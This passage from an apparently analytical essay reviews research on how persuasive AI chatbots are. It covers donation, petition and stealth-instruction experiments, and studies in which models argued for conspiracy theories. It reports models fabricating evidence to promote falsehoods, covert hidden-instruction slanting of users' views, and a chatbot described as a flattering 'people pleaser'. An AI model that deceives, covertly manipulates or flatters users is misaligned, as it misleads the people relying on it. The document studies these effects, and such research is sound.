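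Researchers could test whether people are persuaded by the number of facts or by their relevance. They could give one group 37 relevant facts and another group 12 relevant facts mixed with 25 that had little to do with the question. If both groups changed their minds equally, the number of facts would explain the effect. Researchers could also give people a day to look things up before asking for their final opinion. Outsiders can't judge the arguments because AISI has released only 24 of the conversations. It withholds the others because they often contain personal data and because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

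Until someone runs such tests, the evidence suggests that AI changes minds largely by giving people reasons, but gives them too many to examine. A voter can ask a friend about each of a canvasser's three arguments, but one who has read 37 claims from an AI will probably remember only a few and come away with the impression that one side had much more evidence.

### Persuading people to act

Campaigns and charities care more about what people do than about their opinions. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

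The first version of the paper reported that, compared with a control group, AI increased the average donation by 17 pence and the professional canvassers increased it by 6 pence. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) gives more recent figures of 21 and 7 pence. In both cases, AI added about three times as much as the canvassers.

Linch thinks this overstates what the experiment showed, because giving away part of a pound may be weak evidence of how people make real donations. The objection is fair, especially since participants had only just received the money. But the canvassers faced the same participants and the same bonus, so the experiment is still some evidence of how persuasive AI is compared with them.

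In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding test by asking 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Talking with AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the second, according to Faisal, the share rose from about 21% to about 40%.

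The versions of AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. In the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, which compared eight strategies, it was 0.18. These figures are imprecise, because with only 15 combinations a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. But two further results point the same way:

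- **Strategy:** giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the techniques by 23.7.
- **Audience:** opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already did.

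The second result makes sense, since there is little room to shift the opinion of someone who already wants nuclear disarmament, but that person may never have signed anything. It also weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. Evidence that people rarely abandon their convictions is a reason to worry less about AI changing those convictions, but AI can still get people to act on them. All eight strategies worked fairly well, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle for a campaign may be getting people to talk to its chatbot.

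The petition study also means that the explanation based on facts may not apply to donations. Participants in the fundraising experiment rated AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how the conversation had influenced them, including questions about techniques that nobody had told the AI to use. AI may be good at everything the questions covered, or people who like a conversation may rate it highly on every question. If the second explanation is right, we can learn little from the ratings about why participants donated.

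### How much is left after months

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants to answer the questions again. The median gap between the conversation and the follow-up was ten months for the first two experiments and five months for the third. About 14% of the AI's original effect remained, or roughly 2 points out of 13. The human persuaders' effect had also faded substantially. When participants in the fundraising experiment received another £1 bonus after about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The researchers had registered their plans in advance for the main experiments, but not for this follow-up.

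Surveys after shorter gaps found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In Chen and colleagues' study, over half of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. The studies covered different subjects and used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and a small part of it can last for months.

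Sceptics can fairly compare this to the canvassing in Ohio, whose effect had disappeared by election day. But a lasting change of 2 points is a lot for a 15-minute conversation with a stranger, and even an effect that fades can matter if it lasts until the person signs a petition or votes.

### Whether there is a ceiling

These experiments show that AI is more persuasive than experts in text, but they don't suggest that it is close to irresistible. An estimate based on the 2025 experiments put the effect of combining the best model, training, prompt and personalisation tested at 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The second figure is large enough to move many people from mild opposition to mild support, but someone firmly opposed would usually remain opposed.

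Several results point to diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points. At that rate, doubling the average effect of 9.4 points through size alone would take nearly a million times as much computing power. Information seems to follow a similar pattern. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, going from 12 claims to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points, and persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that relationship continued, the next 4.2 points would require:

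37 × (37 ÷ 12) ≈ 114 claims

At AI's usual number of words per claim, that is about 5,400 words, more than most people could read in a 14-minute conversation. The reader's time would then be a limit that a faster AI could not remove.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because it assumes that AI improves by adding facts. A better model might instead choose the three facts that matter most to a particular person, as the debaters may have done to some extent. New training methods could also produce another jump like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o. That might be enough to make AI much more persuasive than the best humans, as Linch expects.

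We also can't infer much about the effect of many conversations from the limit on a single one. If the 2 points that remain after some months added up, ten conversations on the same subject would leave a change of nearly 20 points, but the later ones would add much less if they mostly repeated the same facts. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open which is closer to the truth.

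## Whether the effect holds outside experiments

In survey experiments, researchers assign people to talk with a persuasive chatbot. In ordinary life, people have to want that conversation, or the chatbot has to bring up politics while helping with something else. Jacob Teeny, a persuasion psychologist at Northwestern University, gives an example of the latter in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in which someone asks about dinner and the chatbot mentions that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. The stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best test so far of how well this approach works.

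### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them signed up to use the team's own chatbot platform. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to use it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, to familiarize them with it. Average trust in the platform rose slightly during this time, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

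The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups for eight weeks:

- **Stealth (1,422 people):** a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally, for example when someone was already discussing jobs or money.
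- **Control (1,106 people):** the same chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Overt (632 people):** these participants also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

The researchers picked a subject that favoured persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on universal basic income, and it is easy to mention in a conversation about work or household bills. The study also paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so the chatbot had more chances to persuade them than it would have had with many ordinary users.

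Even so, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion only 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued. The single overt conversation moved it 0.36, about ten times as much. When opinion was counted as a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the stealth effect was about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the overt conversation.

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect, and their estimates did not grow over time. The difference between the stealth effect and the effect of the overt conversation is much more certain. Comparing different kinds of people can't explain that difference, because both figures come from the same pool of volunteers answering the same questions.

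### Why stealth did so much worse

This is partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. It raised universal basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the group had never encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to the news digest that all participants received, and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned universal basic income at least once to 60% of the stealth group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

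A mention isn't always an argument, though. When the chatbot was supposed to argue against universal basic income, it often began by acknowledging the benefits. If we count only conversations in which it really argued its assigned side, being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

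0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

If rarity were the whole explanation, this figure would be close to 0.36. The gap between the two kinds of persuasion therefore has two parts:

0.36 ÷ 0.034 ≈ (1 ÷ 0.51) × (0.36 ÷ 0.067) ≈ 2 × 5.4 ≈ 10.6

The rarity of persuasive conversations in ordinary use accounts for a factor of about two, and the weaker effect on people who did hear the argument accounts for a factor of about five. Velez and colleagues emphasize rarity most, but by their own figures, a company that showed its argument to every user would only double the effect.

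The calculation assumes that the instruction made nobody less likely to hear the chatbot argue its side, which is almost certainly true. It also assumes that the instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. This is less certain, because a half-hearted mention might also influence someone, and the true effect per person reached would then be even smaller than 0.07. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.136, so the weaker effect could account for a factor of less than three or much more than five. The people reached were those who happened to talk to a chatbot about money and work, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than the rest.

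There are several possible reasons why the argument had so little effect on people who heard it:

- **Length:** the sentences about universal basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. If AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, a sentence or two should do much less.
- **Fading:** participants in the overt group answered the questions straight after their conversation, while those in the stealth group might have last heard the argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect per person reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the figure for everyone.
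- **Wording:** the chatbot made the case for universal basic income more often and more directly than the case against it.

In the comparison on wording, the overt conversation was about four times as effective as eight weeks of stealth for people who had opposed universal basic income (0.22 against 0.057 standard deviations), and about nineteen times as effective for people who had supported it (0.42 against 0.022). A better-written stealth argument might therefore have narrowed the gap considerably. Neither this comparison nor the one on fading is as reliable as the main result, because the researchers made both only after seeing the data, and people's own behaviour determined who had an opening in the last 24 hours.

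More frequent exposure did not seem to increase the effect. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the effect on their opinions was no larger. This leaves open whether many small exposures add up. The margin of error was about as large as the whole stealth effect, so the test could easily have missed a modest increase, and fewer than two conversations in eight weeks is not much exposure.

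Both of the platform's models could persuade people when they argued openly. In a test with 1,000 online participants before the launch, a single overt conversation changed views of universal basic income by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. In the team's earlier test with social media, where people were already discussing the subject of the hidden instruction, the slant had about five times as large an effect, although it had faded to 0.03 standard deviations about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction. The two tests differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a slant has more effect when someone asks about a subject than when the chatbot has to bring it up.

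### What users noticed

People in the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this would risk driving users away.

The evidence for that is suggestive at best. The differences were less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and the stealth group trusted the platform as much as other participants and sent about as many messages. But the study paid people to stay, so it was poorly suited to detecting whether they would leave. Participants had also agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive material, so they may have been more alert than a typical user.

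There is better evidence that a company would arouse suspicion by making its chatbot more forceful. Participants were much more likely to say that the overt chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the stealth version. The overt chatbot was about ten times as persuasive as the stealth version, but its attempt to persuade was also about twelve times as noticeable, so a company could not easily have gained that influence without making people suspicious.

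The effect could be smaller or larger outside the experiment, for reasons that Velez and colleagues mostly point out themselves. The experiment tested one little-discussed issue, and they expect even smaller effects on issues that divide the parties. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained the models to persuade or given them biased sources. A determined company could write a stronger instruction and do both. It could also increase exposure without changing the chatbot's instructions. The news story and suggested topics nearly doubled the share of people reached in three weeks, and any company controls such features of its own product.

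The result is also weaker evidence about trusted assistants than about quiet edits to a chatbot's instructions. Participants who trusted the platform at the start moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021. People who fear trusted assistants would predict a difference in this direction, but it could easily be due to chance, and four weeks is a short time to build trust. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the experiment ended, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

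### Finding people who will talk

If stealth has little effect, a persuader needs people who are willing to talk openly. Such people seem to be scarce. An often-repeated finding is that only 73 of about 8,000 people agreed to talk politics with an AI. *AI chatbots are becoming experts at changing people's minds. What's their secret?*, a feature in *Science* in August 2026, made the finding widely known. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the feature, the figure comes from Yale University researchers who ran Facebook advertisements offering $1 to anyone who would discuss politics with an AI. The advertisements went to 8,000 people, and 73 exchanged at least two rounds of messages with it.

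That is 0.9%, but many of the other 99.1% probably scrolled past the offer without reading it, as people do with most advertisements, rather than refusing it. To learn how much of the reluctance was about AI, the researchers would have had to offer other people $1 to discuss politics with a human. The figure is still useful to a campaign, which would have to find its audience in much the same way.

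Low uptake doesn't necessarily make persuasion expensive. The estimate by Chen and colleagues that Simon cites includes the cost of reaching people, and still puts chatbots at roughly $50 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those rates, $1 million would persuade about 13,000 to 20,000 voters instead of 10,000. The saving is modest for a technology that can write arguments for almost nothing, which suggests that most of the money goes on getting people to talk to the chatbot. The saving may also be smaller in practice because people outside studies may be more sceptical of AI, as PsyPost notes in its report on the research.

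A more persuasive model would lower a campaign's cost per voter won over, since the same number of conversations would win more voters. But it wouldn't make more people want to talk to the model.

### What the midterms can and can't show

Tadepalli thinks real-world evidence is already enough to conclude that the persuasion found in studies does not carry over to life outside them. Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and governments had superhuman persuaders, we should have seen the results in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and we did not see them.

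Some of this evidence concerns AI-generated advertisements rather than conversations with AI. Such an advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections, and it would be expected to have the same small effect as one made with actors and a camera crew. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on these advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and then did badly, but their defeat doesn't show that the advertisements failed, because nobody knows how the party would have done without them.

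Tadepalli also argues that successful AI persuasion should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans, which polls would have partly missed. Instead, polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This would count against a very large effect, but polls go wrong for many reasons. Supporters of one party may be less willing to answer, or pollsters may misjudge who will vote. A four-point error in the other direction could easily hide a half-point gain for the Republicans.

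The campaigns that used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters provide more relevant evidence. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and gets the same response:

- about 17,000 people reply;
- between 1,700 and 3,400 of them stay for at least an hour;
- if support among those who stay rises by 21 percentage points, as it did in the overt conversations about universal basic income, the campaign gains between about 360 and 710 supporters.

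That is less than a tenth of a percentage point of the voters it texted. Even if everyone who replied were equally persuadable, the gain would be only about a third of a point, and a 21-point rise is a very generous assumption for a choice between candidates. No poll or election result could reveal an effect this small, so the midterms would have looked the same whether or not the chatbots persuaded the people who talked to them. The midterms are good evidence that AI persuaders have reached few voters so far, but they provide almost no evidence about whether those voters were persuaded.

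Much the same applies to foreign influence operations. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on groups that use ChatGPT for covert propaganda. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. As the sceptics would have predicted, an unlimited supply of text did not bring these groups an audience.

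There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this record. The first report describes operations from before AI could out-argue experts, and they mostly posted messages rather than holding conversations. OpenAI can also describe only the operations it catches on its own products, so a group that succeeded using a downloaded model would not appear. Tadepalli asks readers whether an anonymous bot has ever changed anyone's mind, but this has the same weakness, because people remember only the bots they recognised.

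The secret Reddit experiment that Linch describes is a counterexample to the claim that AI persuades only in studies, since its bots changed minds on a live forum, among people who had not signed up for a study. But those people had come to the forum to have their opinions challenged, so the bots did not have to get their attention first. Together with the midterm evidence, this supports the narrower claim in Tadepalli's subtitle, that AI "can't make you listen".

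### Voters who start the conversation themselves

A voter who asks a chatbot a question is already willing to listen to the answer. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT, telling it his political principles and going through the races one by one. He said that in an earlier attempt it had declined to discuss politics at all. This time it offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose, but declined to tell him how to vote. A company can thus change how much political conversation people have with its assistant by changing what the assistant will discuss.

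Some assistants go further and directly recommend a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on an undecided liberal voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the final round of a mayoral election. She asked Claude for strategic options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. No one has reported that Claude was instructed to favour Bass. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt did not.

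The best figures on how common such conversations are come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* gives Anthropic's figures for the 2024 presidential election. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyses data Anthropic released for April and May 2026. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers a week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day.

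| Period | What counts | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 2024, all Anthropic products | Elections | Under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the 2024 election, all Anthropic products | Elections | Just over 1% |
| April and May 2026, Claude in the US | Mainly politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| Late September 2026, Claude.ai in the US | Any mention of politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
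| Late September 2026, Claude.ai in the US | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September 2026, Claude.ai in the US | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day 2026, Claude.ai in the US | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| Election Day 2026, Claude.ai in the US | Elections or voting | Over 5% |

The rows use different definitions, so the difference between 0.5% in spring and 5.75% in September doesn't show growth. The two rows on elections or voting in 2026 seem comparable, and they show a tenfold increase in about six weeks. Free Systems found a smaller effect of the same kind earlier in the year. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% compared with 22 states that voted later.

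These small shares of conversations could still involve a large number of voters. Velez and colleagues cite the September figures as evidence that opportunities for persuasion are rare, and on their own platform about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. But someone who has ten conversations a week has a hundred in ten weeks. If 0.5% of all conversations are about elections, that makes one for every two such users on average, though in practice some will have many and most will have none.

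The more serious objection is that most of these conversations contain no persuasion. Free Systems found that nearly half of political requests to Claude produced an explanation and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. So more political conversations give a slanted assistant more opportunities to influence voters, but they don't increase the influence of a fair one. Velez and colleagues add that people who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably those who follow politics most closely, and whose opinions are the hardest to change. All the figures in the table are for Anthropic's products, whose users may not be typical.

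The point about engaged voters is weaker for minor contests. Anthropic found that users asked Claude for help with the choice itself far more often in judicial races and ballot measures. Someone who follows national politics every day may know nothing about the candidates for county judge. These contests often lack the news coverage that would let voters check an answer, and canvassing persuaded people on ballot measures before AI. One reader of the Free Systems article commented that people ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer they have sought may influence them more than the same information shown to them by a researcher. So voters may come to depend on chatbots first in the contests where they are easiest to persuade.

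The eight-week experiment can't show how much influence chatbots would have there, because its chatbot raised a subject the user had not asked about and always argued against the user's existing view. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that a chatbot may instead select information that supports what someone already thinks, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". The designer in West Virginia had also noticed this tendency, and called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". To measure such effects, researchers could randomly assign voters to receive either balanced or flattering answers to their own questions about a local ballot, and record how they voted, how sure they were, and whether they could state the case for the other side.

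## Whether AI persuades better with truth than with falsehood

Voters who take advice from chatbots would have less to fear from persuasive AI if it were better at persuading people of true conclusions than of false ones. More persuasion would then make people's beliefs more accurate. Simon and Altay expect this, saying that good arguments should help the truth most. If AI is equally persuasive in both cases, finding it convincing gives people little reason to think it is right, and the epistemic concern becomes more serious.

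Jones and Bergen give theoretical reasons on both sides. Epistemic vigilance should help people reject misleading arguments, and in some debate experiments the side arguing for the truth had an advantage. But people judge arguments by how plausible they seem. A system that searched through enough arguments might find "supernormal" ones, which seem more plausible than honest arguments without being true, much as sweets can taste better than the fruit people evolved to look for.

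### What happened when AI argued against conspiracy theories

The first large experiments were encouraging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because the evidence was too weak or did not address each believer's own reasons. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it. A control group talked to the AI about something else. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months (this is the experiment Linch cites). According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

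In 2026 the journal *Science* published a warning about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as they had described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Both main results still hold in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, which were released that September and cover 2,094 people. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

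To find out why the conversations worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two further experiments with 2,193 believers and removed one possible cause at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Original version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
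| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Original version | 14.6 |
| A single message from the AI | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so some of the other changes may have had small effects. Short replies were about half as long and contained a third fewer claims, yet they reduced belief at least as much, so AI may not persuade by overwhelming people with facts. Evidence also matters in election campaigns. In experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when researchers stopped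 them from using facts, as PsyPost reports in *AI can change political opinions*.

Researchers disagree about how well this works on the most committed believers. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell even among the fifth of participants who were most certain, and by 8 points among those who called the theory very important to their view of the world. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) cite their own reanalysis of the 2024 transcripts, which found that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in a theory. Some of these participants thought the AI was naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

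Both findings can be true. Someone who moves from 90 to 82 has changed their mind a little and still believes the theory. Of the people who began the original version of the conversation leaning towards belief, only 16.5% ended up leaning towards disbelief in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second. The transcripts partly explain how the rest held out. Some people dismissed the AI's evidence because it came from official sources they already distrusted.

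The AI also has fewer facts to use when an event is recent. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the approach within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to the AI reduced belief by about 7 points in each case, compared with a conversation about something else. This was roughly half the effect in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on facts and more on urging people to wait for them. It still did much better than a printed list of the known facts, which reduced belief by only about 1 point. Facts seem to persuade more when a person or an AI connects them to someone's own reasons.

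### The same models arguing for falsehoods

In all of these experiments the AI had the better evidence on its side, so they show that evidence persuades people, but not that invented evidence would persuade them less. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. They were then randomly assigned to an AI that argued either for or against the theory, and rated the theory again afterwards. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

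Except in the third experiment, the researchers gave the models permission to lie. Belief changed as follows, in points on a 100-point scale:

| Model | When arguing for the theory | When arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
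| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage on average. In the first experiment falsehood did 1.5 points better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for it.

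These participants had all chosen theories they were unsure about. This made the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. But it means the experiments don't show whether AI could persuade a firm sceptic that the Moon landings were faked.

Truth produced large changes more often than falsehood did. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. If we count only a change that large as being convinced, the likelihood ratio from Maya's example would be 16 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.3, so being convinced would still be some evidence that the argument's conclusion was true. But part of this advantage may come from the scale. Participants started at 55 on average, so they could move down 55 points but up only 45.

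People's impressions of the AI did not protect them from being misled. In the first two experiments, participants thought the AI that promoted conspiracy theories made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. They also rated it as more collaborative and no more biased. This may be because it agreed with something they already half believed. So a company that used customer ratings to find misleading answers would probably miss these.

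*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for questions with known answers. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. When participants never learned the right answers, an AI that had been wrong in every earlier conversation persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the one that had always been right. Arguing for the truth made advisers more persuasive only when participants were already confident in their own answer.

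This fits Maynard's expectation that people become more careful after they catch a system making mistakes. Someone asking who really killed Kennedy usually can't catch them, unlike a student checking physics homework.

### Corrections and what people would share

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had more encouraging results when they tried to correct people who had been misled. At the end of the first experiment, they told the people who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had misled them, and used a second AI conversation to rebut the AI's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%.

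These conditions were close to ideal, though, because the correction came within minutes and addressed the exact claims the person had just read. Outside an experiment, nobody else may know what a chatbot said in a private conversation, so the claim would go uncorrected until the person doubted it enough to check.

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would post against it by 22.2. Hearing the case for it had much less effect. Claude and Grok each increased the share who would post in favour by just under 9 points and Gemini by about 4, and all three increases could be due to chance.

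Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. The posts were imaginary, but if this holds for real ones, AI could persuade many people of a false theory without their passing it on to many others. A belief can still do harm without being shared. If a chatbot persuades someone that a vaccine is a plot, that person may not take it.

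### Telling a model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. This gave truth a clear advantage. The AI still reduced belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, about as much as before, but raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing for one.

It did this in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really try. It often began to give accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest it did argue for the theory, but was only 64% as effective as the standard version. That implies an increase of about 7.8 points in those conversations:

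0.852 × 7.8 + 0.148 × (−14.4) ≈ 4.5 points

Without the conversations that backfired, the instruction would have reduced the effect from 11.9 points to about 7.8. Weaker arguments therefore account for slightly more than half of the total reduction, and the model's failure to argue its assigned side accounts for the rest.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any such instruction. In the fourth experiment, it followed the order to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for it. Only 3.6% of the model's claims in these conversations were false. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the same order in about 90% of conversations or more, so this resistance depends on how a company trains its model and does not come automatically with greater capability.

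Whoever writes a model's instructions can leave out the one requiring accuracy. That instruction can protect users from careless errors in a well-meaning company's model, but a propagandist would omit it and choose one of the models that comply. The instruction also works only if the model has accurate information. GPT-4o had enough information about old conspiracy theories for it to work, but no model could have had accurate information about the gunman's motives in the week after the attack on Trump.

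### Why persuasive settings make more false claims

Conspiracy theories are an extreme case, because nearly all of them are false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* examines accuracy on ordinary political issues, where both sides have true things to say. The researchers used an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, to assess 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate, meaning that they scored above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. But the settings that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate:

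| More persuasive setting | Accurate claims | Comparison | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o, told to use facts | 62% | Same model, other instructions | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, told to use facts (second study) | 56% | Same model, other instructions | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, told to use facts (third study) | 72% | Same model, other instructions | 82% |
| Most persuasive combinations | 70% | Average of all settings | 84% |

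The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall. Such a trade-off is worrying because a company or campaign that selected models only for persuasiveness would unintentionally get more false claims.

Simon concludes from these results that accuracy doesn't seem to matter much to persuasion beyond a certain point. But they are compatible with two explanations. False claims might be more persuasive than true ones, or they might be a side effect of making more claims. The newer GPT-4o made about 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Taking 10 as the comparison gives:

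- **told to use facts:** 25 × 0.62 ≈ 15 or 16 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones;
- **other instructions:** 10 × 0.78 ≈ 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones.

The instruction roughly doubled the number of accurate claims and more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones, as we would expect if the model used its best evidence first and then ran short of good evidence. Because participants received more of both, the extra persuasion might have come from either.

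Two further results favour the side-effect explanation. Across all the settings, a larger number of inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. When they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. The second result is weaker than it seems, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is less than one extra falsehood in a conversation with 25 claims.

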